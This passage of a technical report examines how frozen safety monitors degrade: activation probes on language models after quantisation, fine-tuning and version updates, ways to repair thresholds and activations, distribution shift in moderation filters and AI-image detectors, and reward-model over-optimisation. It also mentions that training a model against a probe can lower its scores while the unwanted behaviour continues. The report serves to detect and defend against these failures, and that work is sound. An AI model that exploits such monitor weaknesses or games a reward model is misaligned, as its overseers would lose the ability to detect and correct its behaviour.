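### Writing the assumptions down

Engineers respond to these failures by making the interface explicit. An assume-guarantee contract lists what a component assumes about its surroundings and what it guarantees if those assumptions hold. For the boiler rule, the assumption might be that the sensor reports in Fahrenheit with an error of at most 2°C, and the guarantee might be that the boiler shuts down by 95.3°C.

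Two parts fit together if the upstream part's guarantees satisfy the downstream part's assumptions. The old sensor's guarantee, "temperature in degrees Fahrenheit", satisfies the rule's assumption. The new sensor's guarantee doesn't, so an engineer could reject the new sensor just by comparing the documents. More generally, a replacement part is safe to install if it assumes no more than the old part and guarantees no less.

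ISO 26262, the international standard for functional safety in road vehicles, applies this idea to suppliers who don't know which car their product will go into. A chip maker, for instance, can develop a microcontroller as a "safety element out of context". The chip maker has to state the safety requirements and conditions of use it assumed, and the carmaker has to check them against the actual car. If an assumption is false, engineers have to assess the mismatch and may have to change the car or the chip.

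The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board wanted a declaration of operating limits for every mission-critical device, and said that one for the inertial unit would have exposed the conflict between the unit's limits and Ariane 5's trajectory. It also told the engineers to find every implicit assumption in the flight software about the values it receives, and to give the documents that justify the code as much attention as the code.

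A written contract still needs someone or something to enforce it. The Mars Climate Orbiter's specification gave the correct unit, but the programmers didn't follow it. Software can enforce some terms, for example by storing a unit with every number and rejecting any sum of pound-force seconds and newton-seconds.

| Case | What the receiver assumed | What it got | A check that would find the mismatch |
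|---|---|---|---|
| Ariane 5 | a value that fits in 16 bits | a larger value | range check, run on the new trajectory |
| Mars Climate Orbiter | newton-seconds | pound-force seconds | unit stored with each number |
| lodash | a list | one item | type of the returned value |
| Hospital records | item 211 | item 220045 | list of accepted codes |

Range checks catch only some unit errors. Liquid water in an unpressurised boiler can't be colder than 32°F, so the boiler's controller could reject any reading below 32. If the technician fits the Celsius sensor when the water is at 20°C, the first reading is 20 and the controller rejects it. If the water is at 80°C, the reading is 80, which is also a plausible Fahrenheit temperature, so the controller accepts it.

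Contracts are much weaker when the upstream part is a learned model. Suppose a network at a factory turns each photograph of a weld into two numbers between 0 and 1, and a frozen rule rejects the weld if the first number is above 0.7. Training happened to make the first number high for cracked welds, though no engineer chose that meaning. Then the factory retrains the network, and the first number becomes high for shiny welds instead. The rule still receives two numbers between 0 and 1, so every check on type, count and range passes.

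Monitoring the numbers over time would help in some cases. If the network used to put 2% of welds above 0.7 and now puts 10% there, an engineer will probably investigate. But if shiny welds happen to be as common as cracked ones, the percentage won't change. The contract could instead state what the learned feature should mean, for example by requiring the first number to exceed 0.7 for at least 95% of cracked welds. Checking this requires testing the network on photographs of welds already known to be cracked.

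The hospital's experts had an advantage because items 211 and 220045 were both described as "Heart Rate". Learned features have no such descriptions, and a probe on a language model depends on thousands of these features through an undocumented interface.

### Which model is answering

A contract with a supplier also depends on knowing when the supplier has changed something. Many companies use language models that run on another company's servers, and they can see little more than a model's name and its answers. *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served*, a 2026 audit, searched the public documentation of seven model developers and six hosting companies for an unbroken chain from the model that underwent a safety evaluation to the one that customers receive. Such a chain requires a version number for the evaluated model, a way for customers to see which version is answering,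 and a clear account of which changes lead to a new evaluation or narrow the earlier safety claims. None of the 13 providers documented the full chain.

*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) reports a similar result for nine developers and seven hosting companies. All nine offered dated or numbered versions, and five documented a fixed version that customers could select. Only two published a central list showing which version each general model name currently referred to. DeepSeek had offered one such name, deepseek-chat, since May 2024 and had moved it through several versions of its model. No developer let outsiders match an answer from its service to the safety evaluation of the model that produced that answer.

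The two audits share much of their vocabulary and may not be independent. Both concern public information, so a provider with complete internal records could still fail. But a customer who runs a frozen filter on the model's answers usually has only the public information.

Choosing a fixed version of the model helps only partly, because a provider can also change the hidden instructions sent with each request, the safety classifiers or the routing of requests between systems. The LessWrong forum post *The name is not the model* describes two routes to a hosted model that behaved differently. About one in ten refusals on one route cited a numbered rule that was absent from the logged instructions, while none did on the other. The customer could not tell whether the model had invented the rule or a hidden layer of the service had added it.

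The audit of 13 providers also included small experiments, in which the researchers found that behaviour could vary with time, language and hosting arrangement. In one, they probed a service over 30 days with settings meant to remove random variation. They could not trace the differences to a cause because no public information tied the service to a particular evaluated model. A customer can run the same kind of check by sending a fixed set of prompts every day. A lasting difference in the answers would be a good reason to retest the filter, even if the customer never learns which part of the service changed.

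## Probes on language models that are updated

Without a written specification of what a language model update must preserve for a probe, an engineer can check the update only by running the old probe on the new model and looking at the scores. Several researchers did this in 2026. Some concluded that frozen probes usually keep working, and others that they fail without warning. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what they measured.

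### When the scores move

Suppose a probe's scores for harmless prompts follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and its scores for harmful prompts follow the same curve centred on 3. A threshold of 2.326 flags 1% of harmless prompts and 75% of harmful ones. The table shows what happens if an update changes the scores and the owner keeps the same threshold.

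| Change to the scores | Harmless prompts flagged | Harmful prompts flagged | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 75% | 0.983 |
| Every score rises by 1 | 9.2% | 95% | 0.983 |
| Every score falls by 1 | 0.04% | 37% | 0.983 |
| Every score shrinks to 0.8 of its value | 0.18% | 54% | 0.983 |
| Harmful scores move to a mean of 1.5 | 1% | 20% | 0.856 |

If every score rises by 1, a service with a million harmless prompts a day will wrongly flag about 92,000 of them instead of 10,000. If every score falls by 1, it will wrongly flag only about 440, which the owner may welcome, but the probe will also miss 63% of harmful prompts instead of 25%.

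A new threshold can undo any change in the table that leaves the AUC at 0.983. For example, if every score rises by 1, a threshold of 3.326 restores the original 1% false positive rate and 75% detection rate. No threshold can restore both rates in the last row, because more harmful prompts now score in the same range as harmless ones. A new probe might still help if other activations hold the missing information.

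*Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence* (Varshney, 2026) tested the same distinction on artificial scores. Adding a constant to every score left the AUC unchanged but cut accuracy at the old threshold from 73.5% to 55.0%. Re-fitting the threshold recovered 91% of the accuracy lost to a large shift, but only 17 to 37% of that lost when the signal weakened relative to the noise. To tell a shift from a weaker signal, Varshney recommends comparing each prompt's new score with its old one.

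### Compression and fine-tuning

Developers compress a model by quantisation, which stores its weights in fewer bits. They often fine-tune with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of extra weights called an adapter. QLoRA trains an adapter on top of a quantised model.

Duan tested twelve such updates on two open models, Google's Gemma-2-2B-it and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Duan trained probes on the original models to detect harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal data, and the difference between requests a model should refuse and safe ones that resemble them. Duan then froze each probe and compared its AUC on the same test prompts before and after the update. Testing six layers, with five samples of training prompts each, gave 2,520 results. Duan counted a fall in AUC of at least 0.05 as large.

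| Update | Results | Median change in AUC | Large drops | AUC below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantisation, standard 8-bit and 4-bit | 480 | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
| Quantisation, weights only | 240 | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| Quantisation, weights and activations | 120 | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA, adapter merged into the weights | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
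| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

Merging the adapter made almost no difference, so the damage came from the new weights, not from how the software loads them. Duan suggests that quantisation does little harm because engineers design it to preserve what the model computes, whereas fine-tuning can move the activations freely. The experiment shows where probes fail but doesn't test this explanation.

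Large drops were most common for probes that detect personal data (57% of results), followed by those for harmful requests (36%), high-stakes situations (21%) and refusal (8%). Part of the gap probably comes from the choice of updates, since two of the seven fine-tuning conditions trained the model to rewrite text containing personal data. Training a model to refuse, however, had little effect on the refusal probe.

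The refusal result may not generalise. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* used the same design with two Qwen models and refusal data. Shire and Kim report that ordinary probes in that study lost an average of 5.1 to 9.7 points of AUC (on a 100-point scale) after LoRA. Probes degraded less when they received each prompt's angles to a fixed set of reference prompts instead of its raw activations.

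The 2,520 results are also weaker evidence than 2,520 independent results would be, because they come from 84 combinations of model, monitor and update, and the results within a combination share most of their training prompts. The contrast between quantisation and fine-tuning is large and appears in both models, so it is probably real, but the exact percentages could easily differ for other models.

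Duan used information available before testing the updated model, such as the type of update and the spread of each probe's scores, to partly predict which probes would fail. An owner with time to recheck 30% of the probes could find up to 38 percentage points more of the large drops by using these predictions than by using simpler methods. When the model was new, the predictions were little better than a table of past averages, so they are less useful to an owner who is about to switch models.

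### Large rotations with small losses

Some frozen probes have kept working after their model went through much heavier training than a LoRA adapter involves. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes on four base models, which had learned to continue text but not to follow instructions. Tsatsos then ran each probe unchanged on two successors of its base model, the developer's chat version and a reasoning model from DeepSeek. DeepSeek had made the reasoning model by training the base model on 800,000 examples curated with its larger R1 model.

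A model's safety direction runs from its average activations for safe prompts to its average activations for unsafe ones. This direction had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees in the successors, but the AUC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027 on XSTest, a set of safe and unsafe prompts that use the same alarming words. On prompts from other datasets, it changed by −0.015 to +0.053.

A linear probe can tolerate such a rotation because it measures position along one fixed direction. If safe and unsafe prompts are 10 units apart and the line between them turns by 30 degrees, they are still 10 × cos 30°, or 8.7 units, apart along the old direction. The part of the movement at right angles to the probe's direction doesn't affect the score. In the reasoning models, the probes kept 88 to 98% of the separation, more than the 82 to 86% expected from the rotation alone.

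Some of the measured rotation may also be sampling noise. When Varshney estimated one model's refusal direction twice, from different prompts, the two estimates typically differed by about 11 degrees. An owner who measured a 15-degree rotation after an update would therefore learn little about the probe.

However, the probes also flagged 29 to 42% of the harmless but harmful-sounding prompts in one test set, so part of what survived was sensitivity to alarming language. Das and Fioretto (2026) had less success in *NeuroFilter* when they moved probes for privacy attacks from Qwen2.5-7B to its chat version. Accuracy was lower at most layers, though it held up at several later ones. They recommend retraining after fine-tuning, since a new probe takes little compute to train.

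### The false-positive rate after an update

Tsatsos judged the probes by AUC, which doesn't measure how many prompts they would flag at a fixed threshold. Shire and Kim measured this for probes that detect harmful prompts, freezing each threshold at the value that gave 1% false positives on the old model. They ran the probes on the new model in 18 cases, covering 16 updates between public models. Some updates turned a base model into a chat model, some were new releases, and others were single stages of post-training.

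False positives at least doubled in ten of the 18 cases and fell by more than half in one. The table gives six examples. The ratios are averages over 1,000 random splits of the harmless prompts.

| Update | False positives, new rate ÷ old rate | Harmful prompts flagged | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1, base to chat | 17.4 | 39.6% → 79.1% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
| Gemma-2-9B, base to chat | 6.8 | 41.3% → 68.1% | 0.920 → 0.921 |
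| Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B, base models | 3.2 | 42.0% → 57.0% | 0.916 → 0.916 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base to chat | 1.6 | 37.1% → 42.7% | 0.909 → 0.913 |
| Tulu-3-8B, last training stage | 0.9 | 82.8% → 81.4% | 0.987 → 0.987 |
| Mistral-7B chat, v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.055 | 73.8% → 36.5% | 0.978 → 0.973 |

In the first Mistral case, the false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. At another layer of the same model, the share of safe XSTest prompts that the probe flagged rose from 5% to 48%. A service that refused every flagged prompt would have turned away many ordinary questions, such as "How can I kill a Python process?" After the later Mistral update, the probe raised almost no false alarms but caught half as many harmful prompts as before.

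The AUC changed by at most 0.0058 in each of the 18 cases, so no probe was stale by Duan's criteria. Both Mistral updates resemble the uniform shifts in the first table. In all ten cases where false positives at least doubled, the probe also caught more harmful prompts, as it would if every score had risen.

It is less clear which kinds of update cause the damage. Eight of the nine cases in the first phase of the study failed, compared with three of nine in the second. The first phase consisted mostly of base-to-chat updates and the second covered later updates, but the prompt format also changed, from raw text to mostly each model's chat format. Shire and Kim therefore do not attribute the difference to the kind of update.

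The direction of a failure can also depend on which activations the probe reads. After the update from Llama-3-8B's chat version to Llama-3.1-8B's, false positives rose to 2.25 times their old rate for a probe that averaged activations over the user's message, but halved for a probe that read only the last token of the formatted prompt. This difference between probes may partly explain why Duan found much larger losses of AUC, since those probes also read the last token. In the last-token version of Shire and Kim's experiment, one AUC fell by 0.048, just short of Duan's limit. Shire and Kim regard the difference between the two studies as unexplained.

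With a looser threshold, set for a target false-alarm rate of 5% instead of 1%, six of the 18 cases failed instead of eleven. However, the owner would have to accept five times as many false alarms even before any update.

Shire and Kim also fine-tuned Mistral-7B themselves to compare training data. After 25 steps on general instructions, the false-positive rate at the worst layer was 1.6 times its target. After 25 steps on a dataset of safety preferences, it was 21 times its target, and further training did not raise it. They suggest that safety training moves harmless prompts towards the side that the probe classifies as harmful. This would be a problem for operators, who probably welcome safety updates most. However, Shire and Kim did only one training run on each dataset.

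### Mean and spread

Two numbers account for most of the change in false positives: the mean and the standard deviation of the scores for harmless prompts. Shire and Kim take the old score x of each harmless prompt and replace it with

μ₁ + (x − μ₀) × σ₁ / σ₀,

where μ₀ and σ₀ are the old mean and standard deviation, and μ₁ and σ₁ are the new ones. They then count how many of the adjusted scores reach the threshold.

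Suppose the harmless scores start with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and an update raises the mean to 0.5 and the standard deviation to 1.5. An old score of 2 becomes 0.5 + 2 × 1.5 = 3.5, and the share of harmless prompts above 2.326 rises from 1% to 11%. A model that allowed only for the shift of 0.5 would predict 3.4%, because it would leave out the effect of the wider spread.

This two-moment model predicted the change in the false-positive rate to within a factor of 1.5 in 90.5% of 63 test cases, against 73.0% for the shift alone. The predictions were recorded in the authors' own repository before any of the test scores existed. Many of the cases were easy to predict because the rate hardly changed. Among the 22 where it did change, the two-moment model was within a factor of 1.5 in 77% and the shift alone in 41%. The two-moment model needs scores from the updated language model, so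 it can explain a change in the rate but can't forecast one.

The same two numbers can be used to check a probe without new labels. The owner keeps the harmless prompts that set the threshold, runs them through the updated model, and computes the new mean and standard deviation. The owner then uses these to estimate the new false-positive rate, assuming a bell curve. The check flags the probe if the estimate has at least doubled or at least halved. Across 156 combinations of update and layer, it caught 92% of the damaged probes and cleared 90% of the others. A check based on Duan's AUC criteria caught 2% of the damaged probes.

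Counting how many stored prompts reach the old threshold worked about as well, catching 94% and clearing 89%. With 1,000 prompts and a target of 1%, about ten will normally reach the threshold, so a count of seven or thirteen is no cause for concern, but a count of 150 is.

### Repairing the threshold and the activations

The simplest repair is to reset the threshold using the new scores of the stored harmless prompts. Shire and Kim found that this returned the false-positive rate to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target in all nine cases they tried. The detection rate then depends on how well the old probe separates prompts on the new model. In most cases it was close to the original or better, but for the Mistral chat model it was 35.1%, compared with 39.6% before the update. The 79.1% in the table above was measured before the threshold was reset, when the probe also flagged 15% of harmless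 prompts.

The stored prompts need to resemble those that set the original threshold. An owner who has only live traffic could instead always flag the same share of prompts, such as the top-scoring 1.5%. This works as long as the proportion of harmful prompts stays the same. When that proportion rose from 1% to 5%, harmful prompts accounted for most of the flagged prompts. False positives fell to between 12 and 31% of their target, and the probe caught only 21 to 32% of harmful prompts.

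Another repair corrects the activations before they reach the probe. Probes usually subtract each activation's average over the training prompts and divide by its standard deviation, and an owner can recompute both on the new model. Recomputing them with the original training prompts, half of which were harmful, brought false positives to between 1.0 and 1.7 times their target. Recomputing them with live traffic, 99% of which was harmless, raised false positives to between 5 and 24 times the target. The original average lay midway between the harmless and harmful prompts. In the worked example this midpoint is 1.5, so centring on harmless prompts instead would add about 1.5 to every score and raise the false-positive rate to 20%.

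Realignment, a more thorough correction, translates the new activations back into the old ones. The toy probe, with weights of 1, −2 and 0.5, gave the activations 0.2, −1.5 and 0.7 a score of 3.55. If an update swaps the first two activations, the same prompt scores −1.55. Swapping them back restores the original score without changing the probe.

Real updates mix thousands of activations, so Duan estimated the translation from data by running the same unlabelled prompts through both models and fitting a matrix A that turns the new activations φ′(x) into approximations of the old ones, φ(x). The frozen probe then computes h(Aφ′(x)). Of the 216 probes tested, 105 did not need repair, and realignment repaired the other 111. Matrices fitted on mismatched pairs of prompts made the results much worse, so the repair depended on pairing each prompt's new activations with its old ones.

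A repair counted as successful if it recovered at least half of the lost AUC or brought the AUC above 0.70. This standard is lenient, since a probe that had fallen from 0.95 to 0.85 would pass at 0.90. Typical results were much better. Probes for personal data returned to an AUC of 0.853 to 0.861, compared with 0.855 originally, and those for harmful requests returned to 0.954 to 0.958, compared with 0.951.

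Shire and Kim then tested whether realignment also repairs the false-positive rate. They fitted the translation with ridge regression, which penalises large coefficients, and with a map that can only shift and rotate the activations. The AUC met Duan's criteria in every case, both before and after realignment. The false-positive rate was still off target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 cases with ridge regression and in 13 of 27 with rotation.

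The two results are compatible because a good ranking doesn't settle the false-positive rate, which depends on where the highest 1% of harmless scores fall. A translation that is accurate on average can still misplace those scores. Ridge regression also tends to pull its predictions towards the average when it can't reproduce the old activations exactly. If this shrinks every score to 0.8 of its value, as in the first table, the AUC doesn't change, but the probe flags only 0.18% of harmless prompts and 54% of harmful ones. A rotation doesn't shrink the activations, which could explain its better results. The evidence for this is mixed, because ridge regression came closer to the target in most pairs when Shire and Kim compared the two methods across all layers.

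An owner can combine the repairs by realigning the activations and then using the stored prompts to set a new threshold. Realignment requires running the old model at least once more. An owner willing to keep the old model running permanently could have the probe read activations from that frozen copy while the updated model answers.

### A simulated collapse

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) report the most alarming result in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, but they did not update a model. They trained classifiers to detect toxic comments from embeddings (the last token's activations, scaled to length 1), then added artificial drift to the embeddings. At a drift magnitude of 0.02, which they describe as 2% of the embedding's length or a turn of about 1 degree, the AUC fell from about 0.85 to 0.50, no better than chance. They conclude that every model update requires a new classifier.

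The arithmetic doesn't support that description. In the paper's formula for random drift, each of the 896 coordinates receives its own noise with a standard deviation of 0.02. The noise vector therefore has a length of about 0.02 × √896, or 0.6, which is 60% of the embedding's length. In so many dimensions, random noise is almost at right angles to the embedding, so it rotates the embedding by about arctan 0.6, or 31 degrees. The noise is also large compared with a typical coordinate, which is about 1/√896, or 0.033, in size.

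Noise of this size could well damage a classifier, but the paper's calculation does not predict that performance would fall to chance. It gives a signal-to-noise ratio of 2.79, just below the paper's threshold for reliable classification. If every toxic comment scored 1 and every harmless one −1, noise at that ratio would still leave an AUC of 0.99.

Another condition in the experiment does involve a turn of about 1 degree. Here the drift adds the same vector, 0.02v, to every embedding, where v has length 1. A linear classifier with weights w and offset b then computes

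w·(z + 0.02v) + b = (w·z + b) + 0.02 w·v.

The last term is the same for every comment, so it does not change the order of the scores. Scaling each embedding back to length 1 afterwards makes a slight difference, because the lengths vary by about a tenth of a percent between comments. The AUC should therefore barely change. Sahoo and colleagues report a collapse in this condition too, which must have some other cause. The software may have processed the drifted embeddings incorrectly, but the published results are not enough to tell.

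They acknowledge that real updates may produce a different kind of drift, and the evidence suggests that they do. Tsatsos measured rotations of up to 35 degrees in real successors with almost no loss of AUC. In the simulation, each comment received its own random displacement, which blurred the two groups together. By contrast, training changes a network's weights, which are the same for every input, so related inputs tend to move together. *Early Learning Shapes Later Directions of Representation Change in Continual Learning* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that changes in image networks were structured, with those during later training favouring a small set of directions that had emerged early on. Their measurements exclude any shift common to all images.

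Sahoo and colleagues also report that instruction tuning made toxic and harmless comments about 20% harder to separate. They compared a base model with 0.6 billion parameters and an instruction-tuned model with 4 billion, so the difference in size could explain the result. Shire and Kim compared base and chat versions of the same size and found that new probes separated harmful from harmless prompts slightly better on the chat versions.

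The paper warns that average confidence is a poor way to monitor a frozen probe, and this holds regardless of what caused the collapse. At the higher level of drift, the classifier's accuracy was close to 50%, but its average confidence had fallen only from 0.85 to 0.73, and 72% of its errors had a confidence above 0.8. This type of linear classifier calculates its confidence from the score's distance to the decision boundary, so a score of 4 means 98% confidence whether the prompt is harmful or an update has moved a harmless prompt to that score.

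### Displaced or erased

Training a new probe on an updated model tests whether the update erased the information the probe needs. Duan did this for 42 cases and recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUC. In Shire and Kim's study, new probes on the updated models matched the old probes on the old models, with a median difference in AUC of +0.002. Most of the damage in these studies therefore came from displacing the information, not erasing it, and a new linear probe was enough to recover the distinction.

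When a frozen probe fails completely, the information it was trained to read may still be present in the model but encoded differently. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* reports a test of probes that predict whether a model will solve a mathematics problem. On OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, the frozen probes were close to chance, with an AUC of about 0.52, while probes trained on that model reached 0.79.

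The evidence for displacement is weaker at the low false-positive rates that operators use. Duan also measured recall with the false-positive rate held at 1%, which amounts to setting a new threshold for each model. Across all the updates, recall still fell by a median of 10 percentage points for harmful requests and 3 for refusal, so a new threshold cannot repair this loss. A new probe or realignment might, but the recovery figures are for AUC and do not show how much of the recall would return.

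Stored harmless prompts cannot reveal such a loss either. In the last row of the first table, the harmful scores fall while the harmless ones stay the same, so the stored prompts give the same mean, spread and false-positive rate (1%) even though detection has dropped from 75% to 20%. Only harmful prompts with known labels would expose the change, so an owner needs to keep both kinds and run them through every new version of the model. The need is greater when developers train a model against the probe, because the frozen probe's score can then fall while the unwanted behaviour continues, as *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) warns.

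## Classifiers and reward models facing new inputs

A frozen filter can become less reliable when its inputs change, even if nobody changes a sensor, a library or a language model. People start to write about new subjects, companies release new image generators, and a policy in training produces answers unlike its earlier ones. In the notation h(φ(x)), h and φ stay the same while the distribution of x changes.

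### Three kinds of shift

Let x be an input, such as a comment on a website, and let y be its correct label, 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. The probability of receiving a given comment with a given label factors in two ways:

p(x, y) = p(x) × p(y | x) = p(y) × p(x | y).

Here p(y | x) is the chance that a given comment is harmful, and p(x | y) describes what harmful or harmless comments look like. Statisticians distinguish three kinds of distribution shift according to which of these factors changes.

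Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, p(x), changes, but the probability of each label given the input, p(y | x), stays the same. Suppose a filter classifies 95% of English comments and 70% of Spanish ones correctly, and the share of Spanish comments rises from 10% to 50%. Its accuracy falls from 92.5% to 82.5%, although its chance of being right about any given comment has not changed.

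In label shift, the frequency of each class, p(y), changes, but the distribution of inputs within each class, p(x | y), stays the same. For example, if a filter flags 75% of harmful comments and 1% of harmless ones, 43% of its flags are correct when 1% of comments are harmful. If the share of harmful comments falls to 0.1%, only 7% of its flags are correct, even though its recall, false-positive rate and AUC have not changed.

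In concept drift, the probability of a label given the input, p(y | x), changes. Suppose 2% of comments containing "weekend gardener" were harmful when annotators labelled the training data. A hostile group then adopts the phrase as a code word, and a year later 60% of those comments are harmful. The frozen filter still gives each comment the same score as it would have before, which is now usually wrong.

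An operator can often notice covariate shift and label shift without new labels. Counting comments by language would reveal the covariate shift. In the label shift, the share of flagged comments falls from 1.74% to 1.07%, and the operator can calculate the new share of harmful comments from that if nothing else has changed. Concept drift may not show up in the inputs if people use the phrase as often as before, so someone has to read and label new comments to detect it.

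### Drift and selection

The formulas describe what changed but not why, and the cause also matters for a frozen component. In drift, the inputs change for reasons unrelated to the component's outputs, such as when Spanish speakers join a website. In selection, a person or an algorithm picks inputs because the component scores them favorably.

Selecting the highest-scoring answers can make a rare error common. Suppose a reward model scores answers from 0 to 10 and gets 999 of every 1,000 exactly right. The remaining answer is worthless but scores 10, higher than any good answer. On random answers the average error is 0.01 points, and an evaluator who checked a hundred of them would probably find nothing wrong.

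If a program generates four answers and keeps the one with the highest score, there is a 0.4% chance that it keeps a worthless one. The chance rises to 63% with 1,000 answers and 99% with 5,000. Drift could also make the worthless answers more common, but only by coincidence.

### Moderation filters

Xin, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *DriftGuard*, tested a toxic-comment classifier on new data. They set its threshold to catch 85% of toxic comments in held-out data of the kind it was trained on, then left it unchanged. It caught 84.5% of the toxic comments in later data from the same source, a collection called Civil Comments.

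Another copy, trained on a different collection called Jigsaw, made more errors when tested on DynaHate, with a recall of 71.1%. People wrote the DynaHate examples with a model in the loop, looking for hate speech that is difficult for classifiers.

Recall makes the DynaHate result look better than it was. The published accuracy and share of missed comments imply that about 55% of the test comments were toxic, and that the frozen classifier flagged 71% of the toxic comments and 63% of the non-toxic ones. Flagging every comment would have been almost as accurate. On the later Civil Comments, the classifier flagged 85% of toxic comments and about 22% of non-toxic ones.

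The two tests roughly correspond to drift and selection. However, the DynaHate writers were working against other models. The two collections may also define their labels differently, so some of the loss could be concept drift.

One of the paper's monitors compares how often short strings of characters occur in old and new comments. It measured a distance of 0.08 for Civil Comments and 0.28 for DynaHate, both below the alarm level of 0.30. A slightly lower alarm level would have caught the shift in DynaHate but not the one in Civil Comments, where the share of comments attacking somebody's identity had risen by 3.3 percentage points. A monitor for identity attacks detected this rise, but it relied on annotations, which a live service may not have.

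Xin and colleagues retrained the classifiers on 800 recent examples, chosen mainly because the old versions got them wrong or were unsure. This raised recall to 87.8% on Civil Comments and 85.2% on DynaHate. On DynaHate, the share of non-toxic comments flagged also rose, from 63% to about 71%, which means much of the gain came from flagging more comments overall, whether toxic or not. Xin and colleagues also used recent data to choose a new threshold for each retrained classifier, but kept the old threshold for the frozen ones. A frozen classifier with a new threshold might have done nearly as well, but they did not test one.

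### Detectors of AI-generated images

Detectors of AI-generated images regularly encounter images from new generators. In *The Synthetic Media Shift*, Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos (2026) ran unchanged detectors on about 21,700 images posted on the social network X between 2023 and 2025. Half were AI-generated, and half were real images with misleading captions. The detectors included two specialised ones, RINE and B-Free, and two general models that can read images, Gemma 3 and Grok 4.1 Fast.

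| Detector | AI images caught, early 2023 | AI images caught, late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| RINE | 74.7% | 39.3% |
| B-Free | 70.7% | 41.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 82.2% | 62.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 61.1% | 45.7% |

The false-positive rates stayed roughly stable, but the newer AI images score more like real ones, so a new threshold would not help much. If AI and real images were equally common in each period, RINE's verdict of "real" was right about 74% of the time in early 2023 and 53% in late 2025, which is little better than chance. Neither the code nor the label "real" had changed.

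This shift doesn't fit neatly into one of the three kinds. New generators changed what AI-generated images look like, which is p(x | y). This also changed p(y | x), because an image without visible flaws was once very probably a photograph and now may not be. The shift is mostly drift, since companies that build generators want realistic images whether or not RINE exists. People who post fakes may also pick the most convincing ones, which would add some selection.

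The labels are imperfect. Chrysidis and colleagues based them on notes that X users had attached to the posts and on Gemma 3's own judgement, which may make Gemma 3 look more accurate than it is. In a manual check, 91% of the labels for AI-generated images were right. Errors on that scale can't explain a fall of 35 percentage points unless the labels became much worse over time.

Benchmark tests show similar failures. *Robustness of AI-Art Detectors under Generator Shift* (2026) reports that detectors trained on art from older diffusion models miss a substantial fraction of images from Stable Diffusion 3.5, which has a different architecture. The detector SAFE was over 95% accurate on three benchmarks and about 50% on three others, according to *Scaling Up AI-Generated Image Detection with Generator-Aware Prototypes* (2025).

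But newer generators do not always defeat a detector. *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (2026) tested five detectors on 33 generators, 14 of which came out after December 2024. The best detector had a mean AUC of 0.961 on all 33 and 0.934 on the newest 14, which implies about 0.98 on the 19 older ones. Between the older and newer groups, B-Free's AUC fell from about 0.94 to 0.89, while that of SPAI, a weaker detector, did not fall.

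These losses are much smaller than those on X. One likely reason is that the researchers retrained every detector on the same new dataset, whereas Chrysidis and colleagues used the detectors' original weights. A detector's age relative to the generators may matter more than its design.

### Reward models in new territory

Reward models are also vulnerable to ordinary drift in their inputs. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) surveys models that score step-by-step reasoning. Many of them, especially those that return a score without a written critique, become unreliable when the subject, difficulty or format of the reasoning changes.

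In *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, Wu and Choudhury (2025) trained a reward model on ratings of short fragments of argument and tested it on long student essays. Its scores correlated with the essay ratings at 0.52, compared with 0.86 for a model trained on essays.

They also derive a limit on the damage:

new error ≤ old error + (K/2) × W.

W is the smallest average distance the old inputs would have to move to become the new ones. K is the most the reward can change per unit of distance. If the old error is 10%, K is 1 and W is 0.4, then the new error is at most 30%.

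A limit like this is useful only if human preferences change as gradually as the scores. Changing one digit in a calculation can turn the better of two answers into the worse one, even though the changed answer is close to the original by most measures of distance. The reward model would give both versions similar scores, and one of those scores would be wrong.

### When the policy follows the score

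Developers usually fit a reward model to an early policy's answers, and later training favours new answers that the reward model overrates. Beyond some point this leads to what researchers call over-optimisation, where the score keeps rising while the quality people perceive stops improving or falls.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far a new policy has moved from the old one. It is the average, over the new policy's answers, of the natural logarithm of the ratio of each answer's new probability to its old one. If the old policy picked evenly among eight answers and the new policy always gives one of them, the divergence is ln 8, or about 2.08.

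The best-known measurements come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Human judgements are expensive, so they let a large "gold" reward model stand in for people and trained smaller reward models to imitate it. They then optimised answers against a small model and scored them with the gold one. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, two formulas fitted the gold score, measured relative to the starting policy:

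- R(d) = d(α − βd) when a program generates n answers and keeps the best;
- R(d) = d(α − β ln d) when reinforcement learning trains the policy.

The constants α and β differ between the two methods and depend on the size of the reward model. Roughly, α measures how much optimisation helps at first, and β measures how quickly the reward model's errors offset that benefit.

With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the first formula peaks at d = α/(2β) = 2.5, where the gold score has risen by 1.25. By d = 5 the gain is gone. Keeping the best of n answers gives a KL divergence of ln n − (n − 1)/n, so the peak is at about n = 1,400. The small model's score keeps rising past that point, so a developer who watched only that score would not know when to stop.

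In practice, developers subtract a penalty from the reward in proportion to the policy's KL divergence from the starting policy. This keeps the policy's answers close to those on which the reward model is accurate, but it also limits how much the policy can improve.

### Correcting the reward model

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) argue in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that collecting more comparisons from the early policy would not remove the problem. As a simplified example, suppose people prefer longer answers up to 200 words and shorter ones beyond that, but the reward model is so simple that it can learn only "longer is better" or "shorter is better".

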